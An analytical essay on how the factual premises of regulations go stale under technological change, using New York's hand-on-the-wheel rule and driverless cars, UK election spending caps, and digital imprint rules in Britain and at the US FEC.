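# How Regulators' Assumptions About Technology Go Stale, and How to Detect It

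## What a regulatory premise is and how it goes stale

A regulatory premise is a factual assumption, stated or unstated, that must hold for a rule to do what lawmakers intended. It goes stale if it was reasonable when the rule was made but has become false while the rule is still in force. New York's law on steering a car is a simple example.

Section 1226 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism*, forbids anyone to operate a moving motor vehicle without at least one hand on the steering mechanism. A driver with a physical disability may use a prosthetic device or aid instead. Legislators amended the section in 1971, according to the New York State Senate's *NY S00065*, a 2019 bill to change it again. Its drafters had no reason at the time to specify that a human would do the steering. By April 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's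 self-driving car company, was running taxis without drivers in ten American cities, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026).

Section 1226 rests on three kinds of premise. The first is about technology, that a car cannot steer itself. The second is about people's behaviour, that a driver with a hand on the wheel will react in time to avoid a collision. The third is about enforcement, that a police officer can check for a hand on the wheel and fine the driver if there isn't one. These premises do not fail independently. Once the car steers itself and the driver's seat is empty, there is no driver to react or to ticket. *S. 10473* (2026), a New York State Senate bill from May 2026, therefore had to replace each premise in the two counties it covered. It would treat the automated driving system as the driver, require the car to reach a low-risk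 state by itself if the system fails, and send notices of liability for traffic violations to the car's owner by post.

### Four ways a rule fails

The fullest account of how this happens is *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (2026), by the Brazilian legal scholar João Pedro Favaretto Salvador. He searched four databases, in English, Portuguese and Spanish, for scholarship that called legal rules "obsolete", followed up the reference lists, and ended with 62 works published between 1930 and 2024. Few of the writers defined the word, so he compared the cases they described. One is New York's steering rule, which he took from *Kickstarting Reconnection* by the legal scholar Kayleen Manwaring, who calls the general problem a "disconnection" between the law and new activities.

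In nearly all the cases, a change in circumstances had undermined something lawmakers took for granted. The change need not be technological. Some of the writers discuss old bans on blasphemous libel, or English statutes that refer to institutions that no longer exist. Salvador counts the belief that a rule's effects are desirable as one of its assumptions, but this is a value judgement, so it falls outside the definition of a premise given above. Public opinion can turn against a blasphemy ban without any factual statement becoming false.

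He defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and it has "become less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects". He identifies four ways this can happen, and several can affect the same rule at once.

New technology may lead fewer people to obey a rule. In copyright law, for example, the internet made copying cheap for infringers and enforcement expensive for the authorities. Far fewer people complied, although the law's aim and method had not changed.

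A rule may also work less well even though people obey it. American wiretapping law was meant to keep private communications out of officials' hands, but Congress wrote it around messages in transit. In a case involving the company Steve Jackson Games, the Secret Service seized a computer that hosted an electronic bulletin board, then read and deleted emails stored on it. The court found no violation of the wiretapping law. Congress had defined an electronic communication as a transfer and left out storage, so reading stored email was not interception. The court did hold the Secret Service liable under separate provisions on stored communications.

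A rule can lose its purpose when technology improves. A California provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that a child born to a wife living with her husband was his, unless he was impotent. Paternity was then hard to establish, and the presumption spared families the speculation. Blood tests came into use in paternity suits in the 1930s, and DNA tests can now establish paternity with high accuracy. Salvador concludes too quickly that the rule has no social goal left to serve. If part of the aim was to shield a marriage and its children from lawsuits, a reliable test does not remove that aim, and may even give people more reason to sue.

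Finally, the rule may do harm. An old property doctrine gave a landowner the airspace above the plot "up to the heavens". The doctrine was harmless while nobody could make practical use of the air. Once aeroplanes arrived, the doctrine would have made every overflight a trespass, and American courts dropped it as the product of "an age of primitive industrial development".

These categories help sort cases, but they don't show how often rules go stale. The 62 works record what legal scholars chose to call obsolete, and 14 of them use the idea only to argue for reforming a particular rule, which gives those scholars some reason to overstate the failure. Salvador also concedes that he offers no measurable indicators. Falling compliance is the easiest failure to document because there are data on infringement rates. Identifying the others depends on how one interprets the rule's purpose, and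 the paternity case shows that readers can disagree widely about that. Salvador treats obsolescence as a matter of degree and does not think that finding a rule obsolete obliges anyone to act. Lawmakers may sensibly keep a partly outdated rule when they have nothing better to replace it with.

### Gaps, lag and bad design

Several other problems look like a stale premise but need different remedies. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorted the legal problems that follow technological change into four types. A new activity may need a special law, as the railways did. Lawyers may be unsure how existing law applies to it. A rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters did not have the new activity in mind. Or a rule may be obsolete, meaning that its justification depends on "a premise that no longer exists".

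Her types and Salvador's do not match exactly. The wiretapping statute would fit her category of rules that cover too little, while he counts it as obsolete. His broader grouping is more practical for catching such failures early, because under either label the fact to watch is whether private messages are still vulnerable mainly in transit.

A stale premise is different from a gap in the law, where there is no rule and so no premise to fail. It is also different from regulatory lag, which is the slowness of institutions to respond, because it is a condition of one particular rule. A rule can also rest on a premise that was wrong from the start. If a hand on the wheel had never helped anyone avoid a collision, Section 1226 would have been badly designed in 1971, and self-driving cars would have nothing to do with its failure. Watching for technological change would not have exposed that mistake,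 though testing the assumption before enactment might have.

Real cases combine these problems. Section 1226 applies to a "person" who "operates" a vehicle, and it is uncertain whether anyone in a driverless taxi fits that description. The rule forbids the service if the passenger counts as the operator, and doesn't apply if nobody does. The 2026 bill resolves this by exempting fully autonomous vehicles from section 1226.

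### The pacing problem and its critics

Many scholars trace stale premises to the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than lawmaking can respond. Of the 50 works in Salvador's sample published since 2000, 42 discuss technological change. These scholars argue, roughly, that new technology is complex, so lawmakers need time and money to understand it, and that it is hard to predict because research is scattered across universities, companies and government bodies. Lawmakers who write rules anyway must rely on shaky forecasts. Technological change also accelerates, they add, because each technology helps people develop the next, so what lawmakers spent time and money learning goes out of date sooner. Legislatures, meanwhile, can take up only a fraction of the possible issues in a session. One writer in the sample warned that new regulations "could be obsolete before they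 even become final". Proposed remedies include technology-neutral drafting, regular reviews and laws that expire.

Ten of the twelve works in the sample published before 2000 do not treat technological change as a main cause of stale premises. Their concern is statutes that nobody got round to repealing, and some argue that courts should update them. So premises went stale and stayed on the books even when few people complained about the speed of invention.

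Bennett Moses objects to the image of law and technology in a race. The image implies that each has a measurable degree of progress, so that one can be ahead of the other, and she found nothing in the literature to justify that. Most inventions need no legal response, and she gives the electric can opener as an example. Legal trouble comes from technologies that let people do something they could not do before, and it can arise whether those technologies arrive quickly or slowly.

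Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and denies that rapid technological change calls for rapid lawmaking. He describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press to generative AI, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that laws written at that point tend to be poor because legislators cannot gather the detailed, shifting information they need, and because the largest companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and are the best organised to do it. Agencies then find the rules hard to revise because procedural demands have made rulemaking slow and legally risky, a condition known as ossification. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson would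 rely instead on general law about harm, contracts and fraud, which judges can apply to new technologies, and would keep new legislation rare, modest and general.

Two of Salvador's cases support Dickinson's advice. The airspace doctrine was judge-made, and judges discarded it when aeroplanes arrived. The wiretapping law was a detailed statute, and the court felt bound by its wording even though this left stored email outside its protection. Section 1226 also supports the advice, since a general duty to drive with care would have needed no amendment for a car that steers itself. But Dickinson's advice mostly concerns rules that do not exist yet. When a narrow statute is already in force and its premise has failed, lawmakers have to amend or repeal it unless judges can read it more flexibly. Ossification makes further lawmaking harder to avoid, because an agency that struggles to revise its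 rules will also struggle to repeal stale ones.

### Three parts of the delay

The delay between a premise failing and the rule changing has three parts: the time it takes someone to notice the failure, the time it then takes the body that can change the rule to accept that the premise has failed, and the time it then takes to change the rule. New York's steering rule shows why it helps to measure them separately.

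Lawmakers first tried to repeal section 1226 in May 2015, when State Senator Robach introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S5280* (2015). He tried again in March 2017 with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4807* (2017), and this time his memo gave the growth of autonomous technology as the reason. The memo described an exemption for cars whose steering technology is engaged, but the bill would have repealed the whole section, releasing every driver from the rule, including those in ordinary cars, for whom the premise still held. The bill reached third reading in January 2018 and ended up in the Senate Rules Committee that June. A third repeal attempt, the New York State Assembly's *NY A02588* (2019), died in July 2020. Robach's own 2019 bill was narrower, exempting only drivers with an automation system engaged.

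Acceptance is harder to date than the other two, because legislators seldom announce that they have changed their minds about a fact. A workable marker is the first official act that makes sense only if the old premise is false. In New York that act came in April 2017, when the state budget relaxed the one-hand rule for a year of road tests. FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program* lists the conditions: a licensed driver in the car, supervision by the state police, and at least $5 million of insurance. Permission to test continued past that first year and was due to lapse again in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *NY Governor Proposes Extension of State Autonomous Vehicle Pilot* (2024) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to extend it for two more years.

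The general rule has not changed. Public.law's copy of *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1226*, accessed in October 2026, still carried the one-hand requirement without exception. Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in smaller cities outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there" (Reuters, *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal*, 2026). *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber had all opposed the plan, and that in September 2026 no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

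So about two years passed between the first repeal bill and acceptance, and more than nine have passed since without a permanent revision. Some of the resistance is about facts. Waymo told THE CITY that, over 170 million miles, its driverless cars have had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the places where it operates. Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, replied that the city first needs truly independent studies, and federal regulators are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a California school. Cars can now steer themselves, but that doesn't settle whether they can do so safely enough among Manhattan's pedestrians and e-bikes. Other resistance is about jobs. New York City licenses close to 180,000 taxi and for-hire drivers, and a law that requires a human hand on the wheel also protects their jobs, though its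 text doesn't mention that purpose. Better monitoring of the technology would have saved New York little time, because its legislators had the relevant fact by 2017.

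## Election spending caps: money as a measure of reach

British election law limits what campaigners spend as a proxy for their influence over voters, which is harder to measure. In *The Regulation of Third Party Campaigning in UK Elections*, the legal scholar Jacob Rowbottom traces the limits to 1883, when Parliament capped what each candidate could spend. Parliament wanted to relieve candidates of the pressure to spend heavily and corruptly reward voters, and to keep contests reasonably fair.

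The 1883 cap went out of date long before the internet. It applied only to spending in support of a particular candidate in a particular constituency. In 1951 the *Tronoh Mines* judgment confirmed that general propaganda for a party fell outside the cap, even if some candidates benefited, so parties could spend what they liked on national campaigns. In 1997 Labour and the Conservatives each spent more than £19.5 million, according to the journalist Chris Bowers, who reviewed the rules in 2017 for the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, a funder of campaigns for democratic reform. On the advice of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, Parliament closed the gap with the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, which kept the local cap and added a national one.

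### The limits and their premises

Candidates have a low spending limit for the weeks before polling day. At the 2024 general election it was £11,390 plus 8p or 12p for each registered voter, depending on the type of seat, according to Wired-GOV's *General election candidate spending and donation data published*. In a seat with 70,000 voters, that is roughly £17,000 or £20,000. The limit for parties is far higher. In 2024 a party contesting every seat could spend £34 million, or about £52,000 per constituency. The party limit also covers a longer period, which for the vote of 4 July 2024 began on 6 July 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* The Electoral Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rules for parties, and the police enforce them for candidates.

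Spending to promote the party counts towards the party's limit, and spending for the purposes of the candidate's election counts towards the candidate's. *Formalism and Realism in Campaign Finance Law*, by the legal scholar Jacob Eisler, explains that an item fitting both descriptions counts only towards the candidate's limit. Party staff salaries do not count towards the party's limit, although staff make up between a quarter and a half of parties' expenses, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* (2026).

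Trade unions, pressure groups and other campaigners have their own limits. At the 2019 election a registered group could spend up to £390,000 across the UK, with no more than £9,750 in any one constituency and no more than £39,000 on backing one party without its authorisation. An outsider supporting a named candidate in the final weeks could spend up to £700.

Campaigners report their spending after the vote. Candidates have 35 days, while parties and groups that spend more than £250,000 have six months, and the Commission then checks their figures before publishing them. The party totals for the July 2024 election came out a year later.

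Spending caps depend on three assumptions. The first is that reach costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on reach. The second is that spending can be assigned to a place, so an official can tell a local campaign from a national one. The third is that a campaign has an identifiable spender who can be held to a limit. Online campaigning has weakened all three, but so far it has weakened the assumption about place the most.

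### How national money reaches one seat

Suppose a party wants to win a marginal constituency and its candidate has nearly reached the local spending limit. Staff at headquarters search the party's database for persuadable voters in the seat and buy social media adverts that only those voters will see. The adverts praise the party and its leader but don't name the candidate. Because the text promotes the party, the staff record the whole cost as national spending and none of it on the candidate's account. The party then sends the Commission the platform's invoice, which may describe the purchase only as "campaign 1", so nobody reading the return can see that the money went to one seat.

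Parties have good reason to do this, because a small number of marginal seats decide general elections. Bowers found that the larger parties typically target between 60 and 100. They also had room under the national limit, which was £19.5 million in 2015. The Conservatives came closest to it, spending £15.6 million. The full £19.5 million would be £30,000 per constituency if spread evenly, but £300,000 per seat if spent on only 65 seats, about twenty times what a candidate could then spend. Bowers quotes a history of the 2015 election in which a rival campaigner guessed that the Conservatives would spend up to £100,000 in some seats and count it as national spending. The returns are too vague for anyone to check this guess.

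The problem predates online advertising. Much of what Bowers describes from 2015 was direct mail and coachloads of activists, and he heard similar stories about other parties going back to the 1980s. The premise about place was already weak when Parliament relied on it in 2000. But a rival can see a coach arrive or pick a leaflet off a doormat, while a targeted advert appears only on the screens of the people it is meant for. Online, parties can also aim more messages, more precisely and more often.

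Digital campaigning was minimal when officials drafted the 2000 Act, and spending on it grew significantly only from 2015, according to Fisher (2025) in *Party finance*. By the 2017 general election it made up 42.8% of the advertising spending that campaigners reported, according to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Regulating Election Finance* (2021). In 2019 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Snapchat alone accounted for about £7.5 million, or 54%. The Committee thought even this was too low, because consultants buy adverts on parties' behalf and parties can record the cost under other headings.

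The Committee considered redrawing the boundary between national and local spending. A single limit for each party would end the arguments over how to classify spending, but parties would probably spend even more in their target seats. Counting all constituency-focused national activity against the candidate would force headquarters to control every local budget. The Committee saw a case for change but no reform that was sure to be fairer, so it asked for better data on where parties spend their money.

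### R v Mackinlay

The boundary reached the Supreme Court through a prosecution over the Conservatives' hard-fought 2015 campaign in Thanet South. Prosecutors charged the candidate, Craig Mackinlay, and two others with offences under the law on candidates' expenses. Before the trial, the court had to decide, as a point of law, whether goods or services that a party gives a candidate count as the candidate's expenses if neither the candidate nor the agent has authorised them.

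In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that items a party provides can count as a candidate's election expenses even without formal authorisation. The party must have provided the item free or at a discount, the candidate or someone acting for the candidate must have used it, and it must be something that would have counted as an election expense had the candidate paid for it. A jury later acquitted Craig Mackinlay, the candidate in the case, and convicted a party official of encouraging or assisting an election offence.

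The ruling stopped candidates from keeping an expense off their accounts simply by withholding approval. But the judges also said that use on a candidate's behalf requires some positive activity by the candidate or agent. Eisler thinks the court reached the right answer by poor reasoning, because the judges compared a candidate who accepts help with one who refuses it and neglected the candidate who says nothing. Targeted adverts can easily involve a silent candidate, since headquarters can run them without the candidate doing anything.

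Some parties had the opposite worry, that candidates could face prosecution over spending they knew nothing about. Ministers agreed, and the Elections Bill of 2021, which became the Elections Act 2022, included an amendment assuring candidates they would not be liable for benefits they did not use or know about. This is fair to the volunteers who run most campaigns, but it may also reward a party for not telling its candidate about spending.

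### What a candidate's limit buys

The table assumes a seat with 70,000 voters and a spending limit of £16,990, which is £11,390 plus 8p per voter. The prices and viewing figures are illustrative assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Method | Assumed cost | Contacts | Contacts per voter in the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet, printed and posted | 50p each | 33,980 leaflets | 0.5 |
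| Targeted social media advert | £10 per 1,000 views | 1,699,000 views | 24 |
| 100 AI-generated clips, shared without payment | £200 in total | 50,000 to 5 million views across the country | 0.001 to 0.1, if views spread evenly over 650 seats |

The number of contacts a campaign can make with leaflets and adverts is the spending limit divided by the price of one contact, so halving the limit halves their reach. But the clips cost about 1% of the limit whether they average 500 views each or 50,000, so Parliament could halve the limit without reducing their views.

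The contacts in each row are not equally valuable. Someone may read a leaflet over breakfast but scroll past a clip in a second. Clips also spread wherever people share them. If views were spread evenly over the country, even 5 million would include fewer than 8,000 in this constituency, less than a quarter of the number of leaflets. Clips about a local hospital or candidate would probably get a larger share of their views there. But a campaign that needs to reach particular voters before polling day still has to pay to do so.

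Unpaid reach is also nothing new. Volunteers have always delivered leaflets and knocked on doors for free, and it is a crime to pay someone to canvass for a candidate. Lawmakers could accept this because the number of volunteers roughly follows the number of people who support a party. AI content doesn't require many supporters. One person with £200 can produce what once took a team, and the result may reach many people or none. Cheap content therefore undermines the premise that reach costs money, in production as much as in distribution.

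The same person may also be hard to identify. Someone who makes the clips without consulting the candidate has spent less than the £700 allowed to outsiders in 2019, and has no return to file. Rowbottom describes a version that does involve money, in which one donor funds several small groups with different names, each below the registration threshold. That threshold was £20,000 in England in 2019, and the Elections Bill later lowered it. The official figures for 2017 can't show how common this is, because they leave out groups below the threshold. They list eighteen registered groups that spent more than the threshold, including Best for Britain, which spent £353,118, more than the Green Party.

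### Warnings and replies

In 2016 Lord Hodgson, who reviewed the rules on non-party campaigners, pointed out that a digital advert is less obviously connected to a place than a poster or leaflet. Parliament did not change the rules before the 2019 election. Bowers proposed in 2017 that the government raise candidates' limits, cut the parties' limits by a matching amount, and find a way to account for Facebook spending seat by seat. A minister had offered talks that March to "break the logjam", but the government committed only to incremental reform.

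The Electoral Commission asked in 2018 for returns that separate digital spending from the rest. The reporting categories did not change, and YouTube and Facebook adverts stayed under the single heading of advertising. Canadian parties must break down their spending on advertising, surveys and voter contact in much more detail. Some of the best British information came from the platforms. The public knows that the Conservatives spent at least £1.8 million on Google adverts around the 2019 election because Google published the figure in its archive.

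Two more warnings followed in 2020. In March the Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, recommended a single code for constituency campaign spending but left national party spending alone as "too politically sensitive". Later that year Kate Dommett and Sam Power published *Democracy in the Dark*. According to the University of Sheffield (2020), they complained that the official insights on spending were still missing nearly a year after the 2019 election, and that even once published they would tell voters little about how campaigners had targeted their money.

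The Committee on Standards in Public Life drew these complaints together in July 2021. It recommended that invoices show the messages used, the areas targeted and the cost of each campaign, that returns record the medium, and that large spenders report within four months instead of six. UK ministers replied that September in the *Government response to 'Regulating Election Finance'* (2021). They promised to look at the proposals in detail but put none of them into the Elections Bill, which did require online campaign material to name its promoter, as printed material already had to. They argued that parties cannot easily control what goes in invoices because suppliers write them, that the law already covered advertising in any medium, and that a list of categories could itself become outdated.

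That last argument is reasonable about scope, since broad wording does keep new kinds of advert inside the limits, but it does not help anyone find out where the adverts went. The Committee had held off changing the split until better data showed the scale of the problem, and the government then delayed collecting that data.

In 2023 the government raised the party limit by about 74%, from £19.5 million to £34 million, to account for inflation since 2000. The Electoral Commission said it had seen no evidence to support the change. Raising the limit with inflation assumes that the cost of reaching voters rises with other prices. This is plausible for leaflets, and higher postage was a large part of the reason for raising candidates' limits before the 2015 election. But Spotlight on Corruption expects the cost of campaigning to fall as digital methods replace mailouts. Working out which effect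 was larger would have required the spending breakdown that the Committee had asked for two years earlier.

Legal procedure helps explain why the party spending limit changed while the reporting rules did not. A minister can raise the limit in line with inflation by secondary legislation, an order made under an existing Act, but new reporting categories need a new Act. In July 2025, seven years after first complaining about the categories, the Commission repeated its complaint in its report on the 2024 election.

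The 2026 Representation of the People Bill aimed to protect against foreign interference, toughen checks on donations and make funding more transparent, according to Steve Reed, then the responsible minister, in *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference* (2026). A clause before the Commons on 2 September, printed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would make parties refuse donations in cryptoassets. The Commons passed the Bill that day, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* (2026). *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported that by 26 November the Bill was in committee in the House of Lords and the government had tabled almost 300 amendments. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, told MPs that month that he welcomed the Bill but that several of its political finance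 provisions needed strengthening. These reforms mainly concern who is paying, so they bear on the premise of an identifiable spender.

The limits themselves are under separate review. In July ministers asked the Electoral Commission whether the limits for parties and other campaigners were still appropriate, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Political party spending limits* (2026). The Commission's *Response to Minister Dixon regarding spending limit review* (2026) cautioned that a thorough job would take time and resources. The government changed soon afterwards, and two new ministers wrote again on 29 August. The Ministry's *Letter to the Electoral Commission* (2026) said that the limits on both parties and candidates were too high, added candidates' limits to the review, and set a deadline of July 2027. The row over Reform UK's record donations was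 then at its height, and Rangarajan said the review would try to ensure that voters trust the system as a "level playing field", according to Nation.Cymru's *Elections watchdog reviews spending limits amid debate over Reform UK’s £72m* (2026).

Within about two years of the first repeal bill, New York legislators accepted that a car could steer itself. British ministers have not yet done anything that makes sense only if the split between local and national spending has failed. The August letter, which came ten years after Hodgson's warning, comes nearest because it puts both limits before the regulator at once.

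### The case for keeping caps

Parties still spend heavily to reach voters. They spent more than £94 million on the 2024 election, about a quarter of it on direct mail, and Labour put more than £12 million into platforms such as Facebook and Snapchat (Mason, 2025, *Election Labour spent 30% more than Tories in campaign*). Candidates spent a further £23 million, up from £16.4 million in 2019, according to Transparency International UK. The caps apply to all this spending, whatever the medium.

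Spending caps can also limit what parties spend. Labour spent £30 million in 2024 and the Conservatives about £24 million, so the old limit of £19.5 million would have cut their combined spending by roughly £15 million. Spotlight on Corruption also says that the higher limit caused the record total, but this is harder to establish. Labour had spent only £12 million in 2019, so the old limit already left room for £7.5 million of its £18 million increase.

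Online campaigning may even make money matter more than it used to. Rowbottom notes that the ban on political adverts on television and radio left outside groups with little to buy. No such ban covers video adverts on social media, so a rich campaign can now spend its money there. The 2024 election gives this partial support. *The Digital Campaign* (2025), a study of that contest, reports that Labour had the greatest capacity to invest in digital campaigning and the Conservatives could not match it, but that smaller parties such as Reform UK and the Liberal Democrats also had success online.

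Limits may also affect who stands for office. Spotlight on Corruption cites a 2017 study of Brazilian mayoral elections by Eric Avis and colleagues, which found that cutting spending limits by 25% made the average candidate 40% less wealthy. The size of the effect may not carry over to Britain. In *Better regulation for digital political advertising in the UK*, the campaign group Who Targets Me argues for keeping the existing caps and adding one for digital advertising. Such a cap would cover only paid adverts, so it would not affect the AI clips in the table.

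None of these arguments justifies the separate limit for candidates. In 2011 the Committee on Standards in Public Life proposed a party limit of £16 million, including staff costs. A party could still spend that sum in 60 seats, at about £267,000 each. Bowers proposes raising candidates' limits while cutting the parties', which would reduce the reason to pass off local spending as national. Smaller parties disagree about this approach. At a Committee roundtable in 2020 a Green Party official called the gap between the limits "crushing", while one from Plaid Cymru feared that a higher local limit would draw still more money into marginal seats. Ministers now want to lower both limits. If the two fall in proportion, a party will have the same reason to record its local adverts as national.

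## Imprint rules: a duty written for print

An imprint is a line on campaign material that identifies who is behind it, so that voters can judge the source. On a British election leaflet, it gives the names and addresses of the printer, the promoter (the person who has the leaflet published) and anyone the promoter is acting for. The Electoral Commission and the police can also use it to find campaigners who should have declared their spending, so enforcing the spending caps depends on it.

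The imprint duty assumes that campaign material is a printed item with the same wording wherever it goes, that it has room for a name, and that officials can find the publisher. A social media post has no printer, its maker may be anywhere, and the platform decides how much text fits.

### Twenty years from warning to duty

According to *The need to rein in the 'online wild west' is now being recognised* (Palese, 2018), the Electoral Commission first asked for imprints on online material in 2003. British parties began to spend heavily on digital campaigning about twelve years later, so the regulator anticipated the failure.

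Scotland acted first, with rules for the 2014 independence referendum that required the promoter's name and address on online material "unless it is not reasonably practicable to include the details". It has required digital imprints at all its devolved elections since 2020, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). The rules for UK general elections did not change. In December 2017 the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended extending them to online material, and the Commission repeated its request in June 2018 in *Urgent improvements needed to ensure transparency for voters in digital age*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson promised to consult "in due course", according to the BBC's *Political ads on social media must be transparent*, and the consultation opened the next month.

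That consultation is a fair marker of acceptance, because it makes sense only if a duty confined to paper no longer tells voters who is addressing them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Transparency in digital campaigning* (2021), ministers committed themselves to change in May 2019, published a technical proposal in August 2020 and settled the policy in June 2021. Parliament then passed the Elections Act 2022, and the duty took effect on 1 November 2023. It had taken about fifteen years to accept the problem, and revising the rule took about five more.

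The fifteen years make ministers look slower than they were, because in 2003 few voters saw campaign material online and the Commission was forecasting. Acceptance came only three years after digital spending took off in 2015. But Scotland had shown by 2014 that a digital duty was workable, and ministers let two general elections and the Brexit referendum pass without one. The Cabinet Office's 2020 *Digital imprints consultation*, which covered the details, called the extension "a natural next step".

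Much of the work after 2018 went into deciding whom the duty should cover. Few people print leaflets, but anyone can post, and ministers did not want to restrict private individuals' speech. They decided that anyone who pays a platform to carry a political advert must include an imprint, while unpaid posts need one only if they come from, or on behalf of, a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a registered campaigner. Ministers also covered people who have declared that they will stand. The Conservative Party had objected that there is no clear point at which a local activist becomes a prospective candidate.

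Some respondents asked for a public library of online adverts. Ministers refused because it would burden campaigners, platforms had begun to build their own, and print has no such library. The comparison with print is weak because print didn't need a library. Anyone could get hold of a leaflet, which is not true of a targeted advert. Ministers therefore kept the old assumption that anyone can get hold of campaign material when they wrote the new law.

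### Pens, text messages and Facebook adverts

American federal law calls an imprint a disclaimer. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance in federal elections, does not require one on bumper stickers, badges, pens and "similar small items" where it cannot conveniently be printed. It also exempts skywriting, water towers, clothing and other places where a disclaimer would be impracticable.

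In 2002 Target Wireless asked the FEC to extend the exemptions to text messages. Hartstein (2002), in *Request of Advisory Opinion*, argued for the company by pointing to bumper stickers and pens, and the wireless industry's trade body, CTIA (2002), also compared a text to a pen or pencil. The mobile technology of the day, not Target Wireless, limited a message to 160 characters, and "Paid for by Smith for Congress" used 30 of them. The FEC agreed that the small-items exemption applied.

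Online adverts were harder to fit into the rules. In 1995 the FEC held that a political committee's website needed a disclaimer. Its *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) records that in 2002 the agency excluded most internet communications from the rules. A federal court rejected that exclusion in 2004, and in 2006 the FEC extended the rules to adverts that people pay to place on someone else's website.

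In 2010 Google proposed to sell search adverts of 95 characters, each linking to a page with a full disclaimer. The FEC allowed this without saying whether the adverts were exempt from the disclaimer rule. The next year Facebook asked the FEC to treat its own small adverts as exempt. The FEC's *Public Comments on Draft Advisory Opinions* (2011) contains a staff draft that would have refused. The staff reasoned that Facebook had chosen the size itself, because it thought larger adverts would disrupt its users' experience, and that a business decision was no reason to drop a legal duty. The FEC's *AOR 2011-09 (Facebook)* (2011) records that the commissioners could not reach the four votes they needed for an opinion. They failed again in 2013 over mobile banner adverts.

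In October 2011 the FEC began writing a new rule. It asked for comments that year and again in 2016 and 2017, proposed two versions in 2018, published two more in 2019 and adopted a final text on 1 December 2022. The rule took effect the following March. Companies had been telling the FEC about the problem in formal requests for years, and 147,320 of the 149,772 people who commented in 2017 wanted stronger rules or some other government action. As in Britain, the regulator had detected the problem. The FEC took so long to act because its members could not agree on how to respond.

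The new rule covers adverts that people pay to place on another person's "website, digital device, application, or advertising platform". The disclaimer must normally appear on the advert itself. If the format's limits mean it would fill more than a quarter of the space, the advertiser may use a shorter version that names the payer and lets the viewer reach the rest in one action.

The FEC did not say how to measure the quarter, but counting characters gives a rough idea. "Paid for by Smith for Congress" takes up 32% of a 95-character Google advert, so the candidate could use the short version. It takes up only 19% of the 160 characters in a standard Facebook advert of 2011, ignoring the picture, so the candidate would need the full disclaimer. By the same measure, the text message that the FEC exempted in 2002 had enough room for the disclaimer. An outside group must also say that no candidate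 authorised its advert. "Not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee" is 56 characters, or 35% of the Facebook advert, so the group could put that statement behind a click, even though voters are less likely to recognise an outside group than a candidate.

The rule did not settle Facebook's original question of whether the small-items exemption covers online adverts, as the law firm Covington points out in *What You Need to Know About the FEC's New Internet Communications Disclaimer* (2023). Sean Cooksey, a commissioner who voted for the rule, wrote that the old exemptions remain and could apply to exceptionally short video clips.

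### How British campaigners use the digital imprint

The British law is broadly worded. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) defines digital material as anything in electronic form that includes text, images, speech or music, except phone calls and SMS. The imprint must be part of the material unless that is "not reasonably practicable", in which case it must be directly accessible from it, usually within one click. The guidance bases its examples on what platforms could do in May 2023 and states that the general principles will still apply when platforms change. One example explains that paying for a Twitter Blue account does not turn every post into a paid advert. Twitter became X before the duty took effect, but the point still applied. Ministers can also update the definitions by secondary legislation.

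The July 2024 general election was the first in which campaigners were under the duty. Dommett, Luke and Gordon (2025) audited compliance in *Making elections more transparent*. They looked up 298 accounts belonging to parties, candidates and campaign groups, and took one recent item from each in up to five formats on Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. They judged that 991 of the 1,140 items they found needed an imprint. About 69% of these had one in some form, and 31% had none.

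Only 56 items, or 5.7%, had a legible imprint inside the material that viewers could see for more than five seconds without clicking. Another 29% had a legible imprint one click away, often on the account's profile page. The guidance permits this only when it is not reasonably practicable to put the imprint in the material itself, yet some posts on every platform included it there. Even if that exception covered all of the 29%, only about a third of the material would have followed the guidance.

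The 5.7% figure depends partly on how the researchers read the guidance, which doesn't specify five seconds or define "legible". The 31% with no imprint is harder to dismiss. The audit concentrated on established campaigners, who have reputations to protect, so compliance elsewhere may be worse. The Electoral Reform Society was still relying on these results in February 2026.

Campaigners had room for imprints but often made them hard to read. Facebook adverts were the most likely to carry an imprint, at 86%, but more than half of those imprints were hard for the researchers to read, most often because the text was tiny. On TikTok, 40% of imprints stayed on screen for less than five seconds. National parties put some kind of imprint on 93% of the items that needed one, compared with 60% to 70% for local parties, candidates and campaign groups. Resources may explain some of that difference,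 though campaign groups had the most legible imprints.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Electoral Integrity Programme evaluation* was more favourable. It found evidence that the police and the Commission had met their duties under the imprint law. This is compatible with the audit, because officials can meet their duties even when many campaigners don't comply with the law.

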